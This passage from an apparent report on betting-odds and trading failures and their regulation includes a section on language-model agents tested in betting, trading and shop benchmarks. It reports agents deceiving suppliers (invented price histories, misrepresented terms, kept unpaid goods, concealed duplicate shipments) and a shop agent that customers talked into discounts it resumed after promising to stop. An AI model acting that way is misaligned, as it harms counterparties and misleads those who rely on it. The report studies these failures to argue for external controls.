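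The FCA based its fine on revenue rather than on the $48m loss. It took 15% of the £480.8m in revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced the hard block that London lacked. It then reduced the result by 45%, mainly for Citigroup's repairs, its cooperation and the PRA's separate action, and by a further 30% for settling early. The fine therefore reflected nine years without the control, although the error lasted only 14 minutes. Gambling regulators could calculate fines for missing checks in the same way.

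## Tests of language-model agents that bet, trade or set prices

Knight's router and Citigroup's trading algorithm followed instructions that engineers had written in advance, as an odds engine largely does. A language-model agent is a program built around a general text model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. It receives a goal in ordinary language, reads information, writes its own plan and acts by calling tools, such as a command that places a bet. The program adds the result of each call to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats.

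An odds engine has a narrower job than a language-model agent. It runs match data through a pricing model. An agent can write a pricing model itself, but it can also ignore the model's output or stop halfway through the task.

No bookmaker is publicly known to let a language-model agent set live odds, so what is known about such agents comes from tests. Kambi has said that AI priced most of its bets, but it didn't say what kind of AI, so its statement isn't evidence that a language-model agent set the odds. A supplier's proposal to use such an agent isn't evidence of live use until customers can bet at the resulting prices.

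In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents bet through a simulated football season. The research company Nof1 gave agents real money to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. The aim, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, was to find out whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

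| Test | Starting money | Length | Runs | Human help | Result | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KellyBench | £220, simulated | One season, 120 matchdays | Five for each of five models | None | Every model lost money on average | −100% to +34% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | $10,000 each, real | 17 days | One for each of six models | None | Four of six lost money | Unknown, with one run each |
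| Project Vend, first phase | Not disclosed | About a month | One | Staff restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | Lost money | Unknown, with one run |

### A football season at bookmakers' odds

The KellyBench agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They had match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008, and bookmakers' odds from just before kick-off. Before each matchday, an agent could write and run its own forecasting code on a computer without internet access. It then bet on match results or on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny was enough. The overround was about 5.3%, so random betting would lose about 5% of the money staked.

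| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and luck played a large part in at least one of them. GPT-5.4's best run won £86.40 from a single £8.64 bet at odds of 10.00. Without that win, the run would have finished below its starting £220.

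The two best averages, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, don't show much forecasting skill either. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average, and a bettor who staked 2% of the bankroll on each of 115 random bets would expect to lose about 11%. The two models differed from the other three mainly in losing more slowly. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

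The models were still being trained after the season ended, so they may have seen the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 but that it had to rely on its forecasting model. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to follow fixed rules and found no sign of cheating. The agents still lost, even though any leak would have helped them.

A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week building one and made 5.1% on the same season, from 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money according to the model's own probabilities, so one profitable season proves little. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A version of a 1997 football model, which refines the Poisson method described earlier, lost 15.4% but still did better than three of the five language models.

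### What over-betting does to a bankroll

The test takes its name from the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For a bet with decimal odds *o* and a chance *p* of winning, the share of the bankroll to stake is

*f* = (*p* × *o* − 1) / (*o* − 1).

The top of the fraction is the expected profit per £1 staked. If it is negative, the rule is not to bet. At odds of 2.00 and a 55% chance of winning, the rule gives a stake of 10% of the bankroll. The table shows what £100 becomes after 100 such bets, of which 55 win.

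| Stake, as a share of the current bankroll | Bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 5% | £146 |
| 10% | £165 |
| 20% | £99 |
| 30% | £20 |

All four bettors have the same real advantage, but the two who stake too much end up with less than they started with. Recovering from a 30% loss takes a 43% gain, and large stakes make such losses frequent.

Over-betting can also come from a wrong estimate of *p*. On the first matchday, one Claude Opus 4.6 run faced odds of 8.00 on Burnley, a newly promoted team, to beat Manchester City, the champions. Its forecasting model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance. The rule then gives

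*f* = (0.401 × 8 − 1) / 7 = 31.5%,

or £69 of the £220. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17, as many bettors do to protect themselves against errors in their estimates. With two smaller bets on the same match, it lost £28.

With the margin removed, the bookmaker's odds implied a chance of about 11.8% for Burnley. If that was right, the expected profit was negative and the correct stake was zero. Repeating such bets would shrink the bankroll at a long-run rate of about 2% per bet at the quarter stake and 18% at the full stake. The smaller stake gave the agent time to find its mistake. It rebuilt its model to rely more on bookmakers' odds, and its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219.

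In many runs, the agent did not base its stakes on an estimated advantage. In nine of the 25 runs, it placed its bets without a principled rule for sizing them. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it when betting. In one run, a Gemini agent placed 13 bets at once on the second matchday, totaling 38% of its bankroll, and later went bankrupt.

One of these stakes was an accident. After about 50 failed commands in a row, Kimi K2.5 sent a garbled command that put £251, or 98% of its bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton. The Kelly stake, as a share of the bankroll, is never larger than the chance of winning, so a 98% stake could be right only if the bet had at least a 98% chance of winning. Simple code outside the agent could have refused the bet.

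### Correct diagnoses that changed nothing

Agents often identified a problem in writing and then carried on as before. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three documents criticising its own method. It correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an overestimate of home advantage, but changed neither. In another run, the agent noticed that Luton had no Premier League history in the data and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it kept losing money on the other two promoted teams. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams.

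Some agents also lost track of the task. One Kimi run wrote 39 times that the season was over, while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. Grady and colleagues also tested Grok 4.20 and Arcee's Trinity but excluded them from the main results because neither model could reliably finish the season, so the published averages leave out some of the worst failures.

Runs that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. The stronger models also updated more often, so updating may explain only part of the gap. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers did not help. When given the checklist that experts had used to grade the strategies, it lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. That suggests better instructions can help considerably, though three runs of one season are limited evidence.

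An odds engine is less exposed to this kind of failure because engineers connect its stake limits to its bets once, and the limits then apply to every bet unless somebody changes the code. In the KellyBench runs, the connection often depended on the agent calling the right function on each matchday.

### Seventeen days of trading with real money

Nof1's trading competition, Alpha Arena, began on 17 October 2025. According to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025), six models traded on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid without human input. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) gives 3 November as the end date and cites Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, as the source of the results.

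All six models in the crypto trading contest received the same instructions. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude Sonnet lost money. ChatGPT lost the most, at 63%, and would have needed a 170% gain to get back to $10,000. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also bet on falling prices more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet rarely did.

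A 63% loss in 17 days probably involved borrowed money or something similar. If a coin's price typically moves by 3% a day, an account holding only that coin has a standard deviation of about 12% over 17 days, and the loss was more than five times that. This looks like over-betting again, although the results alone can't show how each position led to the loss.

The contest avoided one weakness of KellyBench, because no model could have seen the future prices in training. But each model had only one account and traded over one short period, so chance may have strongly affected the ranking, and a second run of the same model might have ranked differently.

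### A shop that sold below cost

Project Vend is the test most like bookmaking, because the agent set prices and customers chose what to buy. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could search the web, message customers and change prices at the checkout. The model did some tasks well, such as finding suppliers for unusual products.

The agent lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others made similar requests. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

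Customers also persuaded the agent to cut its prices. They asked for discount codes in chat messages, then used those codes to argue for lower prices on other purchases. The agent gave all Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, it lost money on any item it had marked up by less than a third. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

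Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Customers can't persuade an ordinary odds engine this way, because they can send it only a choice of bet and a stake. But someone who had already placed a bet could exploit a similar weakness in an agent that reads team news by spreading a false injury report.

In a second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counted these required checks among the most effective changes. However, it changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the effect of each change is unknown.

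A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so having one supervise the other is a poor substitute for an independent check.

Employees could still mislead the newer agents. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, until someone told them that American law bans such contracts. People had to confirm every purchase, and they stepped in when customers had talked the agents into bad decisions.

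### Results for models of late 2026

The models in these three tests are out of date. Newer ones do much better in Andon Labs' simulated shop, where each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, gives these averages over six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
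|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Results still vary from run to run. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranking gives a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 below its predecessor, but that difference may therefore be due to chance.

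Some of the newer models also dealt dishonestly with suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A final balance doesn't show this conduct, so a bookmaker that told an agent to maximise profit would also need to check how the agent treated customers, for example whether it claimed that ordinary prices were obvious errors when they lost money.

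None of this measures betting or trading. A newer benchmark, GDPx, includes quantitative trading as one of 11 fields covered by its 206 tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. The overall score combines fields as different as law and chip design, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent could manage a bankroll for a season.

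### From beating the odds to setting them

An agent that loses money in KellyBench could still forecast well enough to set profitable odds, because a bookmaker collects the margin that a bettor has to overcome. In the GPT-5.4 run that switched to penny bets, the model's log loss was 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the market. Log loss is lower when a forecaster gives more probability to what actually happens. If a bookmaker used that model's probabilities to set odds with no margin, a Kelly bettor with the market's forecasts would increase their bankroll by about 0.3% a match. An overround of 5.3% would far outweigh that advantage.

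But a bookmaker can't choose its bets as freely as a bettor can, because it has to quote a price on every outcome and customers pick the prices that are worst for it. Suppose a bookmaker had used the Claude agent's forecast for Burnley against Manchester City, with the same overround. The forecast gave City a 33% chance, so the bookmaker would have offered 2.88 on City when others offered 1.33. If City's true chance was about 71%, customers would have got back £2.04 on average for each £1 they bet. The agent lost only its £28 stake, but the bookmaker would have kept losing money until a limit or a person stopped it.

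The agents also worked without time pressure. They made 500 to 1,000 tool calls in a season, or about four to eight per matchday, and the odds stayed fixed while they worked. A live engine has to reprice many markets within seconds of a goal. An agent might instead supervise a conventional engine or write its code, but these tests covered neither job.

These results are even weaker evidence about rare disasters. GPT-5.4 avoided ruin in all five runs, but an agent with a 45% chance of ruin per season would also avoid it in all five about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without ruin. That would cost about $6m, since Grady and colleagues put one run of a model like GPT-5.4 at roughly $2,000. The runs would also have to cover many different seasons, because repeating 2023–24 tests the agent against only one set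 of results.

Bookmaking also involves far more decisions than any of these tests. An agent that made one serious mistake in every 5,000 decisions would have about an 80% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a serious mistake, but a bookmaker the size of DraftKings prices tens of thousands of markets a day.

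## What regulators require in share trading and in betting

European firms that trade shares by algorithm must test their software before release, limit each order and have a kill switch that cancels all their open orders at once. The main American rule requires order limits but no kill switch. Betting standards often require bookmakers to be able to close their markets on demand, but they require far less to keep wrong odds from reaching customers.

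### European rules from testing to shutdown

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that let software decide details of an order, such as its price, size or timing. It has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU, so it was in force when Citigroup's trader in London entered the $444bn order.

Before a firm releases a new algorithm or substantially updates an old one, it must test it away from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's systems. Senior managers must designate a person to authorise the release, and the firm must record who made and who approved each material change. Under such a rule, BetEasy would probably have had to test its 2019 update and name the person who approved it. The tests would have found the bug only if they had included a leg on a quarter or half.

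Once the algorithm is running, every order has to pass several automatic checks. Most of them have a close equivalent in betting.

| Control on share orders | Effect | Possible equivalent in an odds engine |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks an order outside a set price range | Refuse a multi whose odds exceed the product of its legs' odds, where the legs make each other likelier |
| Maximum value and volume | Blocks an unusually large order | Limit the payout as well as the stake |
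| Message limit | Stops a flood of orders, changes and cancellations | Limit how many bets the engine accepts per second |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee re-enables it | Close a market after a set number of similar bets |
| Risk threshold | Blocks orders that would take the firm past its own limits | Limit the combined liability on a match |

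A bookmaker would need both a throttle and the limit on payouts. A throttle that closed DraftKings' multis after 20 bets would have taken effect in Massachusetts in about 86 seconds, but the same throttle would have done nothing at FanDuel in 2018, where only 12 customers bet at 750–1.

A firm may override a block on an order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

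While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000. People must respond "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no deadline in seconds for this. This is a weakness, because prompt alerts did not lead Citigroup's monitors to act.

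The regulation's "kill functionality" is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always have access to the control or be able to contact someone who does. Cancelling open orders doesn't stop a faulty algorithm from sending more, so the firm also needs arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself. It must review and test its arrangements for such emergencies every year.

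The exchange can also stop a firm's orders. Companion rules published by Better Regulation, a legal information service, require trading venues to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its orders, including at the member's request, so a firm can ask for help when its own controls fail. A bookmaker normally sells bets directly to customers, not through an exchange, but a supplier such as Kambi could offer the same service to the bookmakers that use its engine.

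Each year, risk managers must also assess the firm's algorithms and controls in a report that internal auditors check and senior managers approve. As part of this assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months. This tests capacity, so an engine that calculated wrong prices at a normal speed could still pass.

### American brokers and their limits

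The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on total exposure. They must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. They must check for these errors in single orders or in bursts of orders over a short period.

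The limit on total exposure addresses a weakness in Citigroup's hard blocks, which let through orders worth $196bn in total because they checked each order separately. However, brokers set their own limits. The rule requires these to be "appropriate" and controls to be "reasonably designed", so a broker can set a limit too high to be useful and learn only after an accident that the SEC considers it inappropriate.

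The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial checks, even if another company supplies the software. It must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. According to *Market Access Rule*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, the broker's periodic tests of the controls are the basis for that certificate. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

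The SEC's rule doesn't mention a kill switch or require a broker to test each algorithm before using it. A broker could comply with automatic limits alone, but if a limit failed, the broker would have no separate way to stop trading.

### What supervisors found at trading firms

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the exchange. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

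The FCA also found that some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions or had no written testing procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the software. Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff barely understood them.

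The FCA worked mainly from the firms' own yearly assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. The review is therefore good evidence about how firms organised their controls, but weaker evidence about whether a kill switch would have worked in an emergency. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), two of the firms also had to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem or has done so.

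After the sudden fall in Nordic shares in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' order controls across the EU. Most firms had such controls, but their quality varied. In response, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives detailed advice, which it describes as non-binding.

Much of ESMA's advice would have helped at Citigroup and Knight. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It recommends that soft warnings require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, the firm should apply limits to the original order, to each part and to the running total. These limits would catch a loop like the one in Knight's router.

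ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic when software chooses the price or quantity, even if a person approves each order, so the firm still needs the controls. A betting regulator could treat odds the same way when a trader clicks "accept" on hundreds of prices an hour, since the trader can't check many of them properly.

ESMA advises firms to keep an unconditional power to suspend outsourced algorithms without the supplier's consent. A bookmaker would similarly need its own switch to stop a supplier's odds from reaching customers.

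ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may call for new tests. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. For example, if an engine retrains every week and each time raises its estimate of the chance that one type of bet wins by 0.2 percentage points, an estimate that began at 50% will pass 60% after a year. The fair odds will have fallen from 2.00 to about 1.66. Comparing each version with the previous week's would show little change, so the firm also has to compare the current model with the last version it fully tested.

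### What betting standards cover

Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private company that tests gambling equipment, publishes GLI-33, a technical standard for betting systems. Regulators can adopt all or part of it. A draft of version 2.0, dated 30 June, was open for comment until 31 July (GLI, 2026).

The draft requires a stop control that can suspend all betting, a single event or a single market on demand. The time and reason for each suspension must be recorded. Bookmakers must also have a written procedure for suspending markets by hand. Similarly, Connecticut's technical standards already require online betting platforms to be able to disable wagering on demand (State of Connecticut, 2021).

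An operator can have a switch and still not use it in time. In 2019, BetEasy was able to close its markets but took 4 hours and 50 minutes to do so. The EU sets a five-second deadline for alerts about unexpected behaviour. The GLI draft has no equivalent, though even the EU's deadline would not have forced BetEasy's staff to act.

If critical parts of the system lose contact with each other, the affected parts must stop the operations that depend on the connection. They may discover the failure only when they next try to communicate. Like a limit on the age of data, this rule does not catch wrong numbers that arrive on time.

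The system must also check at least once every 24 hours that its critical software matches the approved versions. A check like this might have exposed the server that Knight's technician missed, if Knight had registered the new code as the approved version. It would not have found BetEasy's bug, because the faulty code was the version BetEasy meant to run.

The draft is much less specific about wrong odds. Bookmakers must have procedures for setting odds, logging them and monitoring changes, and must manage or pass on their risk in some way. An independent laboratory tests the system and normally has access to its source code. But the draft's clauses on odds don't require anyone to show that a pricing model is accurate before release, and they don't set a maximum liability. The system must record bets and payouts above amounts that the regulator chooses, but this rule doesn't require it to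 block them.

Two other provisions could change how bookmakers treat customers. A bookmaker would need the regulator's approval to cancel a bet after the result is known. It could cancel and refund a bet but not change it in any other way. A regulator that adopted the second provision would apparently prohibit what bet365 did in 2025, when it cut the odds on winning bets from 34.00 to 3.00.

Massachusetts and New Jersey have stricter rules on cancellation. A bookmaker there needs the regulator's approval to cancel bets made at wrong odds, even before the event. The regulator can then examine the fault, but only after customers have bet.

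In Britain, the Gambling Commission's remote technical standards concentrate on fairness to online customers. Bookmakers must explain, for instance, that live broadcasts run late and that other people may have more recent information. Independent testing focuses on random number generators and games such as slots, not on the models behind football odds. The standards don't require a kill switch for an odds engine. The manager in charge of a gambling company's IT generally needs a personal licence, so there is often a named person to hold responsible. But that person doesn't have to approve each pricing model.

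### Sports contracts on American prediction markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, oversees Kalshi and similar exchanges, which offer contracts on sports results. Their customers trade with one another or with professional market makers, many of whom quote prices automatically.

The CFTC places the main duties on the exchange. Principles it adopted in 2020 require exchanges to apply risk controls to electronic orders before they trade, to have rules against disruptions, and to notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions. Exchanges must also be able to pause or halt trading. In 2015 the CFTC proposed placing duties directly on many automated traders, including a duty to have a way to cancel their orders at once, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

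These duties guard against disruption more strongly than against wrong prices. A market maker can post an impossible quote, like those Rana and colleagues found on Kalshi, without disrupting the exchange. The market maker will lose money on the quote if it is too generous to the other side.

### The EU AI Act and its stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automatic output. The Act also requires a company that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

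For an odds engine, the safe state would usually be a closed market. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting betting odds. The list covers areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. It includes software that prices life and health insurance for individuals, so the act can cover pricing where lawmakers consider the service important enough.

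ESMA notes that AI-based share trading is also outside the list, though the European Commission reviews the list every year. ESMA adds that an AI system that deals directly with people may still have to meet transparency rules. A bookmaker's chatbot could be such a system even if the odds engine is not.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Neither date affects odds engines unless lawmakers add them to the list.

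The GLI draft has a more relevant rule on automated decisions. Where a regulator prohibits it, a bookmaker could not let software alone use personal data to make a decision that significantly affects a customer. Depending on how the regulator interprets "significantly", this could include a stake limit that a learned model sets from a customer's betting history. A person would then have to take a meaningful part in the decision before it became final.

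### American bills on AI in sports betting

The best-known federal proposal, the SAFE Bet Act, is mostly about marketing. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko reintroduced it in March 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The bill would stop bookmakers from using AI to track an individual's bets or to create promotions for a particular person. It would also stop them from using AI to create gambling products such as microbets, which are bets on very small parts of a match, like the next pitch in baseball. This last ban comes closest to regulating pricing, because a bookmaker can hardly offer thousands of such markets without software to price them. But the AI provisions would not require bookmakers to test their odds or install a kill switch.

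### The regimes compared

| Regime | Stop control | Checks before an order or bet | Named person | Testing in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU share trading | Cancel all open orders at once | Hard limits on price, size and messages | Approver for each release or substantial update | Required for algorithms |
| US share trading, SEC rule | Not specified | Limits on total exposure and on erroneous orders | Chief executive certifies the controls | Not specified for algorithms |
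| US prediction markets, CFTC rules | Exchange can pause or halt trading | Exchange's own risk controls | None specified for pricing | Exchange tests its own systems |
| Betting, GLI-33 draft | Suspend all betting, an event or a market | General duty to manage risk | None specified for pricing | Laboratory tests the system, not the accuracy of odds |
| Online betting in Britain | Not specified | No limit on the bookmaker's liability | Licensed managers | Games and random number generators |
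| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Stop button or similar procedure | Not specified | Trained people with authority to oversee the system | Required |

### The case for and against stricter betting rules

A bookmaker's error does much less damage to outsiders than a broker's. FINRA's *Market Access* describes the SEC's rule as meant to protect the broker, other market participants and the stability of the financial system. Citigroup's orders lowered the price of Swedish shares for everyone who wanted to sell at that moment. BetEasy's odds of 1,506.02 directly affected only BetEasy and the customers who took them. If a bookmaker went bankrupt, the people most at risk would be its staff, investors and customers with money in their accounts. The GLI draft deals with customers' money separately, by requiring cash reserves and segregated accounts.

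Stricter rules could also make the industry more concentrated. Suppose testing, documentation and a yearly audit cost €200,000 a year. A bookmaker that takes €50m in bets a year at a 10% margin keeps €5m, so the cost would be 4% of what it keeps. For the supplier Kambi, with revenue of €162m, it would be about 0.1%. Small bookmakers would have another reason to replace their own engines with a large supplier's, and a fault at a large supplier affects dozens of companies at once.

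However, bookmakers bear the losses from their errors only where they have to pay the winning bets. BetEasy and bet365 passed most of the cost of their errors to customers by cancelling or repricing winning bets. Bookmakers also have little financial reason to look for odds that are too short, because customers bear that loss.

Regulation can't remove the risk, since the share-trading rules applied to Citigroup in 2022 and didn't prevent its trading error. But they gave regulators grounds to fine the firm for its missing controls, regardless of how much it lost that day. Most of the betting regulators in the earlier cases considered only whether the customer or the bookmaker should have the money.

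A reasonable compromise would be to let a bookmaker cancel bets only if it has adequate controls. To qualify, it would have to test updates before release, limit its combined liability, rehearse closing its markets and have a named executive certify all this each year. A bookmaker that preferred to pay every winning bet could manage its engine more freely. Regulators would still have to decide some disputes about whether controls were adequate. They would also need a separate check for odds that are too short, such as an audit of a random sample of multis.

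## The cases compared, with the checks and stops that would have helped

Betting rules mostly let bookmakers decide how to prevent wrong odds, so past failures are the best guide to which controls are worth having. The table covers seven failures in betting and two in share trading.

| Failure | Cause | How long it lasted | Who noticed | From noticing to stopping | Money at risk | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
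| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code left on one server | 45 minutes | Senior staff, at the opening | Most of the 45 minutes | About $460m lost | Knight |
| FanDuel, 2018 | Error in the live-odds feed | 18 seconds | Unknown | Unknown | More than $130,000 on two tickets | FanDuel |
| Sportsbet, May 2019 | Model update, later only partly reversed | About two days | A trader, by chance | Unknown | More than A$675,000 | Sportsbet |
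| BetEasy, 2019 | Bug in a software update | 40 to 64 hours | Staff | 4 hours 50 minutes | About A$340,000 for five customers | Customers, who got back their stakes |
| Bellagio, 2020 | Start times typed in wrongly | About 1.5 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly $250,000 | Mostly customers, who got back their stakes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Value typed into the wrong field | 14 minutes | The trader who made the error | 3.5 minutes | $444bn order; $48m lost | Citigroup |
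| DraftKings, 2023 | Supplier's first-quarter totals shown as full-game totals | 13 minutes | Customers, within 3 minutes | Unknown | About $575,000 in Massachusetts | DraftKings in two states, mostly customers elsewhere |
| bet365, 2025 | Fault in a pricing tool | At least 20 days | Staff reviewing large payouts | Up to 11 days | A$32,452 for three customers | Those customers; bet365 for earlier winners |
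| DraftKings, 2025 | Trader marked a player as not playing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $934,000 in Massachusetts | DraftKings |

### Ordinary faults that customers found first

Four of these failures began in software, two in data feeds, and three when a person entered something incorrectly. None of the published accounts attributes a failure to a machine-learning model that learned the wrong pattern from its data, although FanDuel and bet365 described their faults too briefly to rule it out. Most of these companies needed the ordinary care any business should take when it changes software or accepts data from a supplier.

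Customers often found the errors before staff did. BetEasy's first complainant bet at odds of 1,506.02 the day before BetEasy noticed anything. Purdum writes that bettors are typically the first to spot wrong odds, and that even if a bookmaker makes only one mistake in a week, customers will exploit it within minutes. He also quotes Adam Bjorn, a former professional bettor who now manages the odds at Prime Sports, an Ohio bookmaker, and who does favours for customers who alert him to errors and rarely restricts their accounts.

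Bookmakers could also pay for such reports. DraftKings' possible payouts in Massachusetts grew by about $44,000 a minute, so a $5,000 reward that ended the betting one minute sooner would have cost much less than the possible payouts it prevented. Only customers who have not bet on the error should receive the reward, since it would otherwise add to the winnings of people exploiting the error.

At Knight and BetEasy, staff knew about the problem but were still looking for its cause while the losses grew, so discovering it earlier would not have been enough. Citigroup's trader was quicker, partly because they understood the order and could also cancel it.

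Suppliers may have paid some of the bookmakers' costs, but the contracts between them are private. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's minutes, two commissioners asked in 2023 whether SportCast could be liable for the bets. Jacob List of DraftKings replied that he wasn't comfortable discussing supplier contracts in public. A supplier that has to compensate bookmakers has a stronger reason to check its data before sending it.

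### What each minute costs

The expected loss before a stop is

*L* = *b* × *s* × *e* × *t*

where *b* is the number of bets per minute, *s* the average stake, *e* the expected loss per unit staked and *t* the number of minutes until betting stops.

Most of the inputs come from DraftKings' figures for Massachusetts. Customers placed about 14 bets a minute with an average stake of $23.50, and the bets would have returned about 138 times the money staked if they had all won. If half the money was on bets that would win, the bookmaker would expect to lose 0.5 × 138 − 1 = $68 for each $1 staked, or about $22,400 a minute.

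The formula assumes a steady flow of bets, but news of an error spreads. If the betting rate starts at *b* and doubles every *d* minutes, the number of bets after *t* minutes is

*b* × *d* × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) / 0.693.

The table assumes that the betting rate doubles every three minutes. No bookmaker has published minute-by-minute figures for such an error, so the table includes two versions. In one, betting starts at DraftKings' average rate. In the other, it starts slowly and reaches the same total as steady betting after 13 minutes.

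| Betting pattern | Bets after 2 minutes | Loss after 2 minutes | Bets after 13 minutes | Loss after 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 14 a minute | 28 | $45,000 | 182 | $291,000 |
| Doubling, from 14 a minute | 36 | $57,000 | 1,161 | $1.86m |
| Doubling, from 2.2 a minute | 6 | $9,000 | 182 | $291,000 |

Stopping after 2 minutes instead of 13 avoids 85% of the loss with steady betting and 97% with doubling. A late stop is still worth making, because more than half of the loss in the two doubling examples comes in the last three minutes.

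The losses in the table depend heavily on how much of the money was on winning bets. If the share was only a tenth, the expected loss falls to $12.80 for each $1 staked, and every loss in the table shrinks by about four fifths. The comparison between an early and a late stop stays the same.

### Six layers of control

A bookmaker can act at six points: before it publishes a price, when it accepts a bet, when betting looks unusual, when software closes a market, when a person uses the kill switch, and before it pays a winner. The earlier it catches an error, the fewer customers the error affects.

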